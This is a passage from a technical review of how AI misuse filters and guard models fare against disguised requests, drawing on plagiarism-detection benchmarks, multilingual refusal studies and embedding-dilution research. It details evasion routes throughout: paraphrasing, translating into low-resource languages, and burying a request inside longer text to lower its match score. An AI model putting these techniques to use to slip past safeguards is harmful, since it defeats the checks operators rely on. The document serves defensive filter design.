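The last column of the table is hard to interpret because its passages differ from the rest in length as well as wording. Short passages are harder to detect however they are written, and some detectors discarded very short matches to avoid false alarms. A recall of 0.02 therefore doesn't mean that rewording alone hid 98% of the text. The rewriters also had instructions to disguise the passages heavily, which many real plagiarists wouldn't bother to do.

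Comparing the 847 short passages with one another avoids most of the problem with length. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues used a clustering program to sort them into six groups with similar mixtures of changes. In the easiest group, the rewriters had left whole stretches of text intact and made about eight changes per passage. In the hardest, they had made about 14, and a tenth of these recast the meaning, a larger share than in any other group. The recall of Nawab and colleagues' software was 0.40 on the easiest group and 0.03 on the hardest. It was between 0.09 and 0.13 on three other groups, whose passages also had about 14 changes each but few that recast the meaning. So the amount of rewording accounts for most of the drop, and the kind of rewording for a smaller part. The kind made almost no difference to Muhr and colleagues' software, whose recall was 0.35 on the easiest group, 0.04 on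 the hardest and 0.04 to 0.07 on those three.

A filter that compares words can therefore recognize a stored request fairly easily when only a few words have been replaced with synonyms, but it has more trouble when somebody has rewritten the whole request. Rewriting a whole passage by hand is tedious, but people can now have a language model do it.

### PAN 2025: rewriting by language models

By PAN's 2025 task, embeddings had largely replaced the methods of 2010, and language models had replaced the paid rewriters. Greiner-Petter and colleagues paired each of 100,000 scientific articles with the one most similar to it in subject. In most pairs, they replaced between a fifth and all of one article's paragraphs with rewritten paragraphs from the other. About 69% of the pairs in the final collection contain plagiarism. They used Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), a version of DeepSeek-R1 (32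 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) to do the rewriting.

The rewriting had three levels. For about 60% of the copied paragraphs, the organisers asked the model only for a paraphrase. For 30%, they asked for new sentence structures and as few of the original words as possible. For the last 10%, they asked for a complete rephrasing, allowed the model to add general knowledge, and supplied the preceding paragraph so that the result would fit its new surroundings.

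Four teams took part, and the organisers added four baselines. In the table, both measures pool all characters.

| System | Method of comparison | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN 2012 baseline | Shared n-grams | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| jrluo | TF-IDF and word overlap, then a trained classifier | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Llama baseline | Paragraph embeddings | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui | Several measures of sentence similarity | 0.38 | 0.67 |
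| yukino | Averages of word embeddings | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| foshan-university | Sentence embeddings | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2 baseline | Paragraph embeddings | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Linq baseline | Paragraph embeddings | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Software that looked for shared n-grams missed 92% of the copied text. The jrluo team's software used a trained classifier but still missed 88%, probably because it first discarded every pair of sentences with few words in common. A misuse filter that first discarded requests with few words in common with known examples would have the same weakness.

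All three embedding baselines matched each paragraph to the nearest paragraph in the source and applied a threshold set on the training data, but their recall ranged from 0.36 to 0.82. The best, Linq-Embed-Mistral, is a model trained specifically to find relevant texts, whereas Llama and Qwen2 are general language models. How well embedding matching catches paraphrases therefore depends on the embedding model, so an operator needs to know which one a filter uses. It may also depend on the data, since nearly all of these systems did worse on an older PAN collection.

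Even 0.82 probably overstates the method's performance. Every system had its lowest recall on the heaviest rewriting, which made up only a tenth of the copied paragraphs, and nearly every system did best on the lightest, which made up most of them. An average over the whole collection therefore mainly measures how well a system handles light paraphrase. Someone trying to hide a request has no reason to stick to those proportions. However, the heaviest level allowed the models to add material, so some of the drop in recall may come from new content rather than new words.

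Almost all the systems detected Mistral's paragraphs most easily. Mistral was by far the smallest of the three models. It often added explanations or invented facts, and sometimes repeated itself in a loop. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suggest that its paragraphs were easier to detect because it paraphrased less well. If they are right, better models will produce paraphrases that are harder to match.

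### Honest text on the same subject

A lower threshold would catch more paraphrases but also raise more false alarms. PAN 2025 tested for false alarms with unplagiarized articles in which a language model had only polished some paragraphs.

All four teams' systems flagged a smaller share of the polished text than of the plagiarised text, by up to 20 percentage points. The Qwen2 and Llama baselines flagged a larger share of the polished text. The Llama baseline flagged it about twice as often as actual plagiarism, and more than three-quarters of the characters it flagged were not plagiarised. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to how they built the collection. Two articles on nearly the same subject have similar paragraphs throughout, and these models' embeddings are too coarse to distinguish a shared subject from a shared source. That explains why the two baselines had so many false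 alarms, but not why they flagged polished text more often than plagiarised text.

The library's filter could likewise score an innocent question about *Treasure Island* higher than a disguised request for a book report. No threshold would then block the disguised request without also blocking the innocent question.

Lee, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made their harmless texts difficult in a similar way. Their collection, *PlagBench*, contains 46,500 pairs of texts, for which three language models paraphrased and summarised scientific abstracts, short stories and technology news. For the pairs without plagiarism, the models received two keywords and the first two sentences of the source and wrote their own continuation, which has the same subject and kind of prose as the source but different details.

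The team tested eight detectors on 810 pairs that people had checked. The table combines the results for all three rewriting models and leaves out summaries and the three weakest language models.

| Detector | Verbatim copies found | Paraphrases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero (commercial) | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Prepostseo (commercial) | 52% | 14% | 4% |
| Similarity-based research detector | 82% | 84% | 20% |
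| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 18% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99% | 94% | 10% |

The two commercial checkers almost never flagged unplagiarized texts, but they missed most of the paraphrases. Rewording doesn't explain all of these misses, because the checkers also missed about half or more of the verbatim copies. Lee and colleagues think the checkers may have failed to find the sources on the internet, or may only match strings. The research detector, which relies on semantic similarity and text alignment, found paraphrases as easily as verbatim copies, but it also flagged one in five of the unplagiarized texts.

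GPT-4 Turbo did better on both counts. It received both texts together with definitions of each kind of plagiarism, and it had to reason before it answered. Its test was stricter than the other detectors' because a paraphrase counted as found only if the model classified it as a paraphrase. An exemplar-matching filter could similarly use embeddings to find the few nearest exemplars and a language model to compare each with the request. That would take more computation, and a 10% false alarm rate would still be very high for a filter that receives mostly harmless requests. However, harmless requests usually resemble the exemplars much less than these continuations resembled their sources.

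PlagBench may make paraphrase look easier to detect than it is. When three people judged whether a rewriting kept the meaning and quality of its source, all three agreed on only 52% of the labels for paraphrases, compared with 87% for texts without plagiarism. They tended to disagree when the rewriting was complex and shared few words with the source. The team removed the pairs with the least agreement, which was a sensible way to get reliable labels but probably also removed some of the most heavily disguised paraphrases.

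### Longer texts and the case for matching

In 2023, some researchers recommended matching because it withstood paraphrase. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that a company could recognise its own language model's text by storing everything the model produced and matching any suspect text against the store. An exemplar-matching filter uses the same rule.

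They tested it on long answers to questions, about 300 tokens each, written by GPT-2, OPT-13B and GPT-3.5. Another model rewrote the answers, and at its heaviest setting it changed both the wording and the order of the content. They set the threshold so that 1% of human-written answers would cause a false alarm. With 3,000 answers in the store, BM25 found 96% to 98% of the most heavily rewritten ones, and an embedding model found 85% to 88%.

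Word matching with BM25 beat embeddings here, even though shared n-grams had done so badly at PAN, because BM25 matches single words rather than runs of words and needs only some of the distinctive ones to survive. An answer of 300 tokens contains plenty of names and technical terms that have no good synonym. The embedding model also had difficulty distinguishing different answers to the same question. When the team put the answers of all three language models into one store, the embedding model's recall fell to between 75% and 85%, while BM25's stayed at 94% or above.

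Recall also falls as the store grows. A harmless text is more likely to have a close neighbour among 15 million stored texts than among one million, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, and some paraphrases then fall below it. When the store grew from one million to 15 million texts, recall dropped from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of Project Gutenberg books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text in the style of Wikipedia. Adding exemplars to a misuse filter's bank should likewise raise the threshold it needs, although even a large bank is far smaller than these stores.

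Recall depended much more on the length of the query than on the size of the store. When Krishna and colleagues used only the first 20 words of each paraphrase as the query, BM25 found less than 25% of them. Recall then rose steeply and began to level off at about 50 words. This supports the suspicion that P4P's passages were hard to detect partly because they were short. It also limits how far the result applies to misuse filters. "Write my book report on Treasure Island" has seven words, so a pupil who rewords it leaves very little for any measure to match. The high figures are a better guide to long jailbreak prompts, which provide as much evidence as a long answer, but only if the bank contains the original.

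Later work weakened the case somewhat. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2025), Sadasivan et al. found that repeated paraphrasing could greatly reduce detection rates, including for detectors that use retrieval, often with only a slight loss of text quality.

### Trained classifiers also react to wording

A trained classifier doesn't depend on closeness to any one example, but its verdict can also change when only the wording changes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a chatbot's response is safe. One such model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

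The researchers had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, reword a set of responses and discard any rewording that changed the meaning. They then calculated the label flip rate, the share of responses for which at least one rewording moved the score across 0.5. Before any repair, the six models had the following results.

| Score of the original response | Label flip rate |
|---|---|
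| 0.25 or lower (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 (ambiguous) | 24% to 83% |
| 0.75 or higher (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.8% |

The top row is worrying because between a third and three-quarters of the responses that a guard model confidently rejected had some rewording it would have accepted. Responses rated safe almost always kept that rating, so in this test rewording caused many more misses than false alarms.

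These rates count a response if even one of its rewordings flips, so they are not miss rates. If each of ten rewordings had a 10% chance of escaping, 65% of responses would have at least one that escaped. The unsafe group may also have been small, judging by round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%. And some of the rewordings probably did change the meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos checked Qwen against human ratings of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted as equivalent met their standard for very similar meaning, though stricter settings raised this figure. One of their examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access," which a guard model could reasonably score differently.

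The study also tested responses, not users' requests. Responses differ from requests in length and style, and often contain the harmful content that a request only asks for. Guard models that judge requests may be more or less sensitive to wording than the ones tested.

To repair the problem, Pinneri and Louizos trained the guard models to give all the rewordings of a response the same score. For rewordings with scores p₁ to pₙ and a common target t, training reduces the average distance from the target:

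loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n.

The training needs no human labels, but the choice of target matters. If five rewordings of a response score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, their mean is 0.44, and training towards it would turn three fairly confident rejections into borderline ones. In tests, training towards the mean made the models more consistent, partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. Pinneri and Louizos instead chose a target that depends on how the scores are spread. If most are low and a few are much higher, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.2 in this example. If most are high and a few are much lower, it is the 75th percentile. If the spread is even, it is the 40th, which leans slightly towards caution.

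With this method, the label flip rate for confidently unsafe responses fell from an average of about 50% to 10% for the three larger models, and from about 55% to 7% for the three smaller ones. Accuracy on the benchmark rose by one to three percentage points for five of the six models and barely changed for the other. Consistent labels can still be wrong, however, and the two ShieldGemma models were correct on fewer than half of the benchmark's responses both before and after training.

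The repair also worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of rewording. Pinneri and Louizos tested four styles that they had not used in training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. For confidently unsafe responses, training lowered every model's label flip rate, but only to between 17% and 37%. For confidently safe responses, the rate rose in three of the six models, which means more false alarms on harmless text in an unfamiliar style. The larger Granite Guardian model, for example, reversed its verdict on at least one version of 27% of these responses, up from 19% before training.

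## Translation: the same content in another language

Translation can change a text in two ways that are easy to confuse. The text can end up in another language, as when a pupil asks the library's chatbot "Escribe mi informe de lectura sobre La isla del tesoro" instead of "Write my book report on Treasure Island." Or someone can translate it into another language and back, which researchers call cyclic translation. The result is English with somewhat different wording.

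Translation into another language and cyclic translation, which returns the text to its original language, have very different effects on word overlap. A Spanish version of "The committee approved the budget after a short debate" is "El comité aprobó el presupuesto tras un breve debate." The two sentences have 15 distinct words between them but share only "debate", and they have no 3-grams in common. Translating the Spanish back might give "The committee approved the budget after a brief debate", which shares seven of nine distinct words and five of nine distinct 3-grams with the original. Cyclic translation is therefore mostly paraphrase, often light, although changes can build up over several languages. PAN's 2014 competition tested it as a separate kind of disguise.

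The pupil's Spanish request, by contrast, shares no word with the English exemplar, so n-gram overlap, TF-IDF and BM25 all score it zero, and any threshold above zero would miss it. The pupil may not be trying to disguise anything, since many people write to chatbots in their own language.

### How detectors compare texts across languages

The most common approach to detecting translated plagiarism is to translate all the texts into one language and then compare them as usual, according to *Detecting Cross-Lingual Plagiarism Using Simulated Word Embeddings* (2017). This requires a good translation system for each language, and translating a large collection takes a lot of computation.

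A detector can also compare texts in related languages without translating them, by counting the runs of letters they share. In *Deep Investigation of Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection Methods*, Ferrero, Besacier and colleagues (2017) weighted three-character runs by TF-IDF and compared texts by cosine similarity. If we ignore accents and runs that cross a space, the English committee sentence contains 28 distinct three-letter runs. The Spanish version contains seven of them, including "com" and "mit" from "comité" and all four in "debate". A German version, "Der Ausschuss billigte den Haushalt nach kurzer Debatte", contains only four, and a Japanese version in Japanese script would contain none.

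A third approach describes both texts using a shared set of concepts. One version uses Wikipedia articles that exist in both languages. The software scores an English text's similarity to each English article and a Spanish text's similarity to each Spanish one. A text about pirates scores high on "Piracy" in English or "Piratería" in Spanish. These articles occupy the same position in the two lists of scores, so the software can compare the lists directly. *A Simple and Effective Method of Cross-Lingual Plagiarism Detection* (2023) describes other versions that use a multilingual thesaurus such as Eurovoc.

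*Detecting Cross-Language Plagiarism using Open Knowledge Graphs* (Stegmüller, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, 2021) uses Wikidata, a public database in which each person, work or idea has one entry with names in many languages. The software looks up runs of one to three words and chooses the entry that best fits the surrounding text. It then adds the broader categories above that entry, with weights of 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 for the first, second and third levels up. "Pi", for example, also counts a little towards "mathematical constant" and "number". Two texts can therefore partly match even if one uses a more specific term than the other.

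Multilingual embedding models learn how text in one language corresponds to text in another, typically from sentences paired with their translations. A filter that matches requests to known examples can then compare them across languages just as it does within one, which makes this the easiest method to add.

Ferrero and colleagues compared several of the older methods by matching each sentence against its true translation and 999 random sentences. Character runs did best for English and French, with an F₁ of 0.49, while Wikipedia concepts scored 0.14. Translating first scored 0.38, but this version only looked up each word in a dictionary, so the result is weak evidence about modern translation software. When the team instead gave each English sentence one correct and one incorrect French partner, the F₁ for character runs rose to 0.96. The two tests did not use identical texts, but the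 score probably rose mainly because true matches made up half of the comparisons instead of one in a thousand. A filter that looks for rare harmful requests has a task closer to the first, harder test.

### The translated cases at PAN

PAN's 2010 collection included passages that software had translated from German and Spanish. Many teams ran every non-English source through a translation service before looking for matches. Potthast, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues reported in *Overview of the 2nd International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (2010) that all of these teams had good precision and recall on the translated passages. The organisers suspected that translations involving a human would be much harder to detect.

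They tested this the next year with the 2011 collection, in which 10% of the cases were plain machine translations and another 1% were machine translations that a person had corrected. The table gives recall, averaged over cases, for the five detectors with the best overall scores in *Overview of the 3rd International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Eiselt and colleagues, 2011). The last column covers English text that people had paraphrased.

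| Detector's developers | Verbatim | Machine-translated | Translated, then corrected by hand | Paraphrased by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grman and Ravas | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Grozea and Popescu | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Oberreuter and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Rodríguez Torrejón and Ramos | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

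The winning detector's recall on machine-translated text was only nine points lower than on verbatim copies and far higher than on human paraphrases. This is probably because translation software tends to translate the same sentence in much the same way each time. When the detector translated the German source into English, it probably got nearly the same words as the organisers had when they made the plagiarised version. Oberreuter and colleagues' detector was almost as good as the winner at finding paraphrases but found essentially none of the translated text, presumably because it didn't translate the sources.

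Hand correction removed the coincidence, and the winner's recall fell to 0.26. Some of that drop occurred because most of the corrected cases were short, as Stegmüller and colleagues point out. They compared nine methods on the same 2011 cases, and the table shows recall for four of those methods.

| Method | Spanish, machine-translated | Spanish, corrected by hand | German, machine-translated | German, corrected by hand |
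|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary network | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Wikidata entries | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Runs of three characters | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Matching character runs worked much less well on German than on Spanish, as the committee sentence would suggest. The Wikidata method's performance dropped least after hand correction. However, the team developed that method themselves and tuned its thresholds for the best results, while the figures for the other methods come from an earlier study.

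A filter could translate each request into English, which would turn a Spanish request into an ordinary matching problem. The columns for hand-corrected and paraphrased text are a better guide to how well this would work than the winner's 0.88. A Spanish speaker who wants a book report writes their own request instead of running the library's English example through translation software, so the English translation of that request is a new wording of the same idea.

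### Refusals in ten languages

Researchers have often found that language models are more likely to answer harmful requests in low-resource languages, which have little training text. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They studied the models' own refusals, not separate filters, but their method helps show what can go wrong when a request is translated.

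The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, each written in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from five companies at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. They ran every prompt ten times in each language on each configuration, which produced 1.9 million responses. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each response was safe. On a sample of the responses, it agreed with one human judge 93% of the time and with a second 97% of the time.

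Safety did not generally drop outside English. Unsafe responses made up 2.3% to 28.1% of the total, depending on the configuration. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier studies would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22% of the English prompts, 15% of the Javanese and Swahili ones and 12% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand the prompts explains little of this difference, because it accounted for only about 2% of Grok's responses in the four languages the team checked. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English.

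Raw rates can't show why a response was unsafe. The prompt may be hard in any language, the language may cause trouble for every model, or the translation of that one prompt may have gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of a question and the ability of a student at the same time. Their model is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

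where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. On the model's side, θ is its general tendency to respond safely and δ is an adjustment for the language. On the prompt's side, β is its difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is whatever difficulty remains for that prompt in that language. The multiplier α is larger for prompts that separate safer models from less safe ones more sharply.

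Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 1, θ = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0. In English, where γ and τ are zero by definition, the probability of a safe response is σ(1.5), or 82%. In a language where γ is 0.2 and τ for this prompt is 1.0, the probability falls to σ(0.3), or 57%. To estimate γ and τ separately, the team chose 40 prompts whose difficulty varied little between languages and held τ close to zero for those prompts.

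Of the other 275 prompts, 44% were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was 17% to 27%. So low-resource languages caused more trouble for particular prompts, even though the overall rates didn't decline uniformly.

Ambiguity didn't explain these differences. Some MultiJail prompts look innocent, such as a question about how to stop criminals from using your credit card details. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as fairly or mostly open to a harmless reading. Such prompts are usually ambiguous in every language, so their ambiguity should mainly affect β, and the team found no significant correlation between ambiguity and τ. Ambiguity does make the raw rates harder to interpret, because refusing a harmless question counts as safe.

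Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered for some of the most extreme cases. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found that 4% were poor or unintelligible and another 7% had noticeable problems. In one Bengali prompt, a request to start a car without its key had become a question about warming it up. A filter's translation step could make the same kind of mistake, so that the filter compares the wrong request with its known examples.

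Most of the models were smaller, cheaper versions, and stronger ones have since replaced many of them, so current rates may differ. The study also didn't test exemplar-matching filters. A model can refuse a Swahili prompt because it understands the request, whereas such a filter has to place the prompt near a stored example.

### A Japanese filter and English questions

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, tested filters that use embeddings. Their chatbot answers questions about Japanese export controls, and the filters are meant to refuse everything else. They set the filters up with 86 questions about export controls and 86 unrelated ones, all in Japanese.

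They compared two filter designs. The centroid filter averages the embeddings of the relevant questions and refuses any query whose cosine similarity to that average is below a threshold. The other filter uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to find the flat boundary that best separates relevant from unrelated embeddings. They then translated 34 unrelated queries into English and measured how many each filter refused.

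| Embedding model | Centroid | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese BERT (Japanese only) | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence-BERT (Japanese and English) | 79% | 97% |
| Multilingual E5 | 100% | 97% |
| BGE-M3 (multilingual) | 82% | 97% |
| BGE Gemma 2 (multilingual) | 100% | 100% |

The SVM was more consistent, missing at most one of the 34 queries, while the centroid filter missed six or seven with two of the models. The results don't establish Rzepka and colleagues' conclusion that the strongest multilingual models let the filter's judgement transfer from Japanese to English. The filter refuses whatever is far from its examples, so an embedding model that placed all English text far from all Japanese text would score 100%. The Japanese-only model did score 100%, though it wouldn't be expected to understand English. To settle the question, the team needed to ask questions about export controls in English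 and check that the filter let them through.

A block-list refuses requests close to known harmful ones, so it lets through the distant requests that an allow-list would refuse. If the embedding model places English far from Japanese, a block-list with Japanese examples lets every harmful English request through. Testing what an allow-list refuses therefore can't show that a block-list will work across languages.

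The team also tried adding export-control terms to the unrelated queries in Japanese. With five added terms, the centroid filter using BGE Gemma 2 refused all 34 queries, while the SVM refused 59%. They present this as evidence that centroids are more robust, but the centroid filter did worse than the SVM with three of the other four embedding models. With Multilingual E5, it refused 18% of the queries and the SVM refused 76%. The choice of embedding model mattered at least as much as the choice between a centroid and an SVM.

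### Do multilingual encoders or translation solve the problem?

For widely used languages, an operator could reasonably argue that translated requests are no longer much of a problem, because a multilingual encoder or a translation step lets one bank of English examples cover them all. Translation software is much better than it was in 2011, when translating documents before comparing them already caught most machine-translated plagiarism.

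Translation can still remove distinctions that a filter needs. In an example from Stegmüller and colleagues, Google Translate rendered three different terms in a German sentence as "economics", so a definition of a branch of economics became, in effect, a statement that economics was a branch of economics. A multilingual encoder avoids the translation step but needs a suitable threshold. If the library's exemplar scores 0.86 against an English rewording and 0.70 against the equivalent request in Swahili, a threshold of 0.75 catches only the English one. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 for every language would block more innocent English questions. The library could set a separate threshold for Swahili, but it would need labelled Swahili requests.

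Training on several languages can introduce new errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual safety classifier, describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the "unsafe" score. A classifier with this fault would catch many harmful requests in Thai or Arabic, but it would also block harmless ones. HaloGuard's developers designed their training data to remove the shortcut, and they report misses and false alarms separately so that a high refusal rate isn't mistaken for good detection.

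*CREST* (2025) proposes a safety classifier that covers 100 languages but is trained on only 13. Its developers grouped the 100 languages into clusters, chose one or two high-resource languages from each, and translated labelled safety data into those languages. They used this data to train a classifier on top of XLM-R, a multilingual language model. The method relies on training in one language also improving the classifier in others from the same cluster. That is most plausible for languages that XLM-R already represents well and least certain for those with little training text.

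Results from related tasks suggest that the gap can be large. Stegmüller and colleagues used an older multilingual sentence encoder to find the translations of 2,000 documents. It ranked the correct one first 66% of the time between Japanese and Chinese, but only 19% of the time between Japanese and English. Japanese and English both have plenty of training text, so the distance between languages can also affect accuracy. The Wikidata method reached 66% for Japanese and English, although it would have less data to use in a language with few Wikidata entries.

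*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that match captions with images. In one set of tests, SigLIP 2 ranked the correct match first about 82% of the time for high-resource languages and 39% for low-resource ones. Other training settings raised the low-resource figure to about 50%. These results show that a model can accept text in many languages and still represent some of them poorly, but they don't measure a filter's recall, because matching images is a different task from matching requests. An operator should therefore measure recall in each language before relying on a bank of English examples to cover it.

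## Restructuring: condensing, merging and embedding in longer text

Restructuring changes how a text's content is divided or ordered, or what surrounds it, and can leave every word intact. Suppose a pupil sends the library's chatbot a long message about a school trip, a lost umbrella and the bus timetable, with "Write my book report on Treasure Island" somewhere in the middle. That sentence matches the library's exemplar word for word, but the filter may still let the message through because it compares the exemplar with the whole message.

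Every matching system divides text into units and gives a single score to each unit it compares. Rewording and translation change the words within a unit, while restructuring changes what content the unit contains, so that the system compares a whole with a part, or one text with a mixture of several. PAN's 2025 task involved little restructuring. Each copied paragraph had one obvious match in the source, which helps explain why Bevendorff and colleagues judged the task rather easy.

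A writer can restructure a text by condensing it, by merging it with others, or by placing it inside something longer. (Spreading a request over several separate messages is a different problem, because no single message then contains the whole.)

### Condensing a long text

Alvi (2020), in *Monolingual Plagiarism Detection and Paraphrase Type Identification*, gives an example of condensing in which five sentences (102 words) from a news report on diabetes became three (35 words). The summariser kept much of the wording, including "Twelve million Americans have some form of diabetes", but dropped the rest of that sentence and two others.

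If we count only 3-grams that fall within a sentence, the summary has 29, the original has 92, and they share 23. The summary's containment in the original is 79%, but the original's containment in the summary is only 25%, and the Jaccard overlap is 23%. A filter would catch this pair if it measured how much of the request appears in the long exemplar, but would give it a low score if it measured how much of the exemplar appears in the request. Catching the pupil's message about the school trip requires the second measurement, so a filter that has to handle both disguises must compute containment in both directions.

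Alvi's software also uses the spacing of the matches. Passages that a summary shares with its source tend to lie far apart in the source and close together in the summary. The software finds the runs of words that two documents share and measures the gaps between them in characters. It treats the documents as a summary and its source if the standard deviation of the gaps differs between them by at least 150 characters. This helped it find 75% of the summarised text in PAN's 2014 collection, where most of the other detectors Alvi lists found less than half.

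The rule measures the gaps between shared runs, so it needs several of them. A summary in the writer's own words may leave too few, and a one-sentence request almost certainly will. Embeddings should handle condensing better, because both an embedding and a good summary preserve the gist of a text. But if the exemplar is a long jailbreak prompt and the new request keeps only its central demand, the exemplar's embedding also represents the material the request leaves out.

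### How a long text dilutes a short passage

Suppose a model represents a text by averaging the embeddings of its sentences, each scaled to length 1. Adding unrelated sentences then lowers the text's similarity to any one of them. If a text has two sentences on unrelated subjects, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its cosine similarity to the first sentence is 0.5/0.71, or 0.71. For k unrelated sentences the similarity is 1/√k, so it falls to 0.5 with four sentences and to 0.1 with 100. Even if the library's exemplar matches one sentence perfectly, adding a single unrelated sentence is enough to bring the score below the threshold of 0.75.

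Sentences in real texts usually have some similarity to one another. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, proved a more general result. If s is the average cosine similarity between pairs of different sentences, the average similarity between the whole text and its sentences is

√((1 + (k − 1)s) / k).

More varied sentences lower s and move the text's embedding further from that of each sentence. If ten sentences all make nearly the same point, the text's embedding stays close to each of theirs, however long the sentences are.

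The typical value of s depends heavily on the embedding model. Gao and colleagues tested three widely used models on a collection of scientific articles and on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and found average similarities of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The table applies these values to a ten-sentence text, on the simplifying assumption that every pair of sentences is equally similar. The last column gives the score of an exemplar that isn't in the text but has the typical similarity to each sentence.

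| Similarity between sentences | Score if the text contains the exemplar | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

A model with high similarities throughout gives a high score to a longer text that contains the exemplar, but this doesn't help the filter, because a text without the exemplar scores nearly as high. When the filter compares single sentences, a perfect match scores 0.8, 0.6 or 0.2 higher than an ordinary sentence for the three models. In a text of ten sentences, the difference shrinks to 0.15, 0.09 or 0.02, and the filter's threshold has to fall between the scores with and without the exemplar.

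The formula is only an approximation, because real embedding models process a text as a whole instead of averaging the embeddings of its sentences. To test it, Gao and colleagues assembled 600 groups of ten sentences, some consecutive, some from different parts of a text and some drawn at random from the whole collection. They joined each group into one text and encoded it with one of the models. The more the sentences' embeddings differed from each other, the further the text's embedding lay from theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

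*SkillRep* (2026), a study of how AI agents retrieve documents that describe skills, separates variety from length more directly. The experimenters lengthened the right document for each request by adding sections from other skills, very generic sections, or copies of the document's own least relevant section. They concluded that unneeded content harms a single embedding by diluting it, not by making the document longer. BM25 lost a similar amount of accuracy in all three cases, as expected from a formula that lowers the scores of long documents.

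Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in a Single Vector*, measured how much dilution can reduce accuracy. One of their tests hides a short piece of information in a long document and checks whether a search for that information ranks the right document first. With an embedding model called Dream, encoding each document whole succeeded 23% of the time on documents longer than 4,000 tokens. Dividing each document into 1,024-token chunks, encoding them separately and averaging the results raised the success rate to 74%. At 32,000 tokens, the success rate was 8% for whole documents and more than 64% for chunked ones. A filter often compares a long request with a short exemplar, whereas a search compares a short query with long documents, but cosine similarity is the same in both directions.

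The chunked version also ends with an average, so averaging can't explain all of the loss. Some of it must occur while the model processes thousands of tokens together. Lyu and colleagues measured the loss for each document with an index:

dilution = (best chunk's score − whole document's score) / (best chunk's score − average chunk's score).

If the best chunk scores 0.8, the average chunk 0.3 and the whole document 0.4, the index is 0.8, which means the document's score is much closer to the average chunk's than to the best chunk's. Chunking lowered the index for 93% of 12,779 samples. But very small chunks did no better than whole documents. Dream's average score over eight measures was 61 with chunks of 128 tokens, 63 with whole documents and 82 with chunks of 1,024 tokens. Lyu and colleagues suggest that very small chunks contain too little context.

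### Merging several sources: PAN 2026

Every sentence in a merged text may come from some source, even though no single source contributes very much. Suppose the library's bank also contains an exemplar about geography homework, and a pupil asks for one essay that serves as both a book report on *Treasure Island* and a geography assignment on trade winds. If the two exemplars are unrelated and the request's embedding lies midway between them, its similarity to each is 0.71, and a filter with a threshold of 0.75 misses it. A filter that uses only the best match ignores the request's resemblance to the second exemplar, whereas a vote among neighbours, as in kNNGuard, can count both.

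Greiner-Petter and colleagues built PAN's 2026 task on merging. They chose 1,000 scientific articles and grouped each with three other articles on related subjects, leaving out near-duplicates. A language model then combined two, three or four articles from each group. It first merged the abstracts of two articles, then cut the merged abstract to about a third of its length, and then wrote a new six-section paper from that abstract and the two articles. It merged any third article with the new paper in the same way, and then any fourth. The team began with abstracts because models that merged full papers directly tended to write something like a survey, which made the merging obvious.

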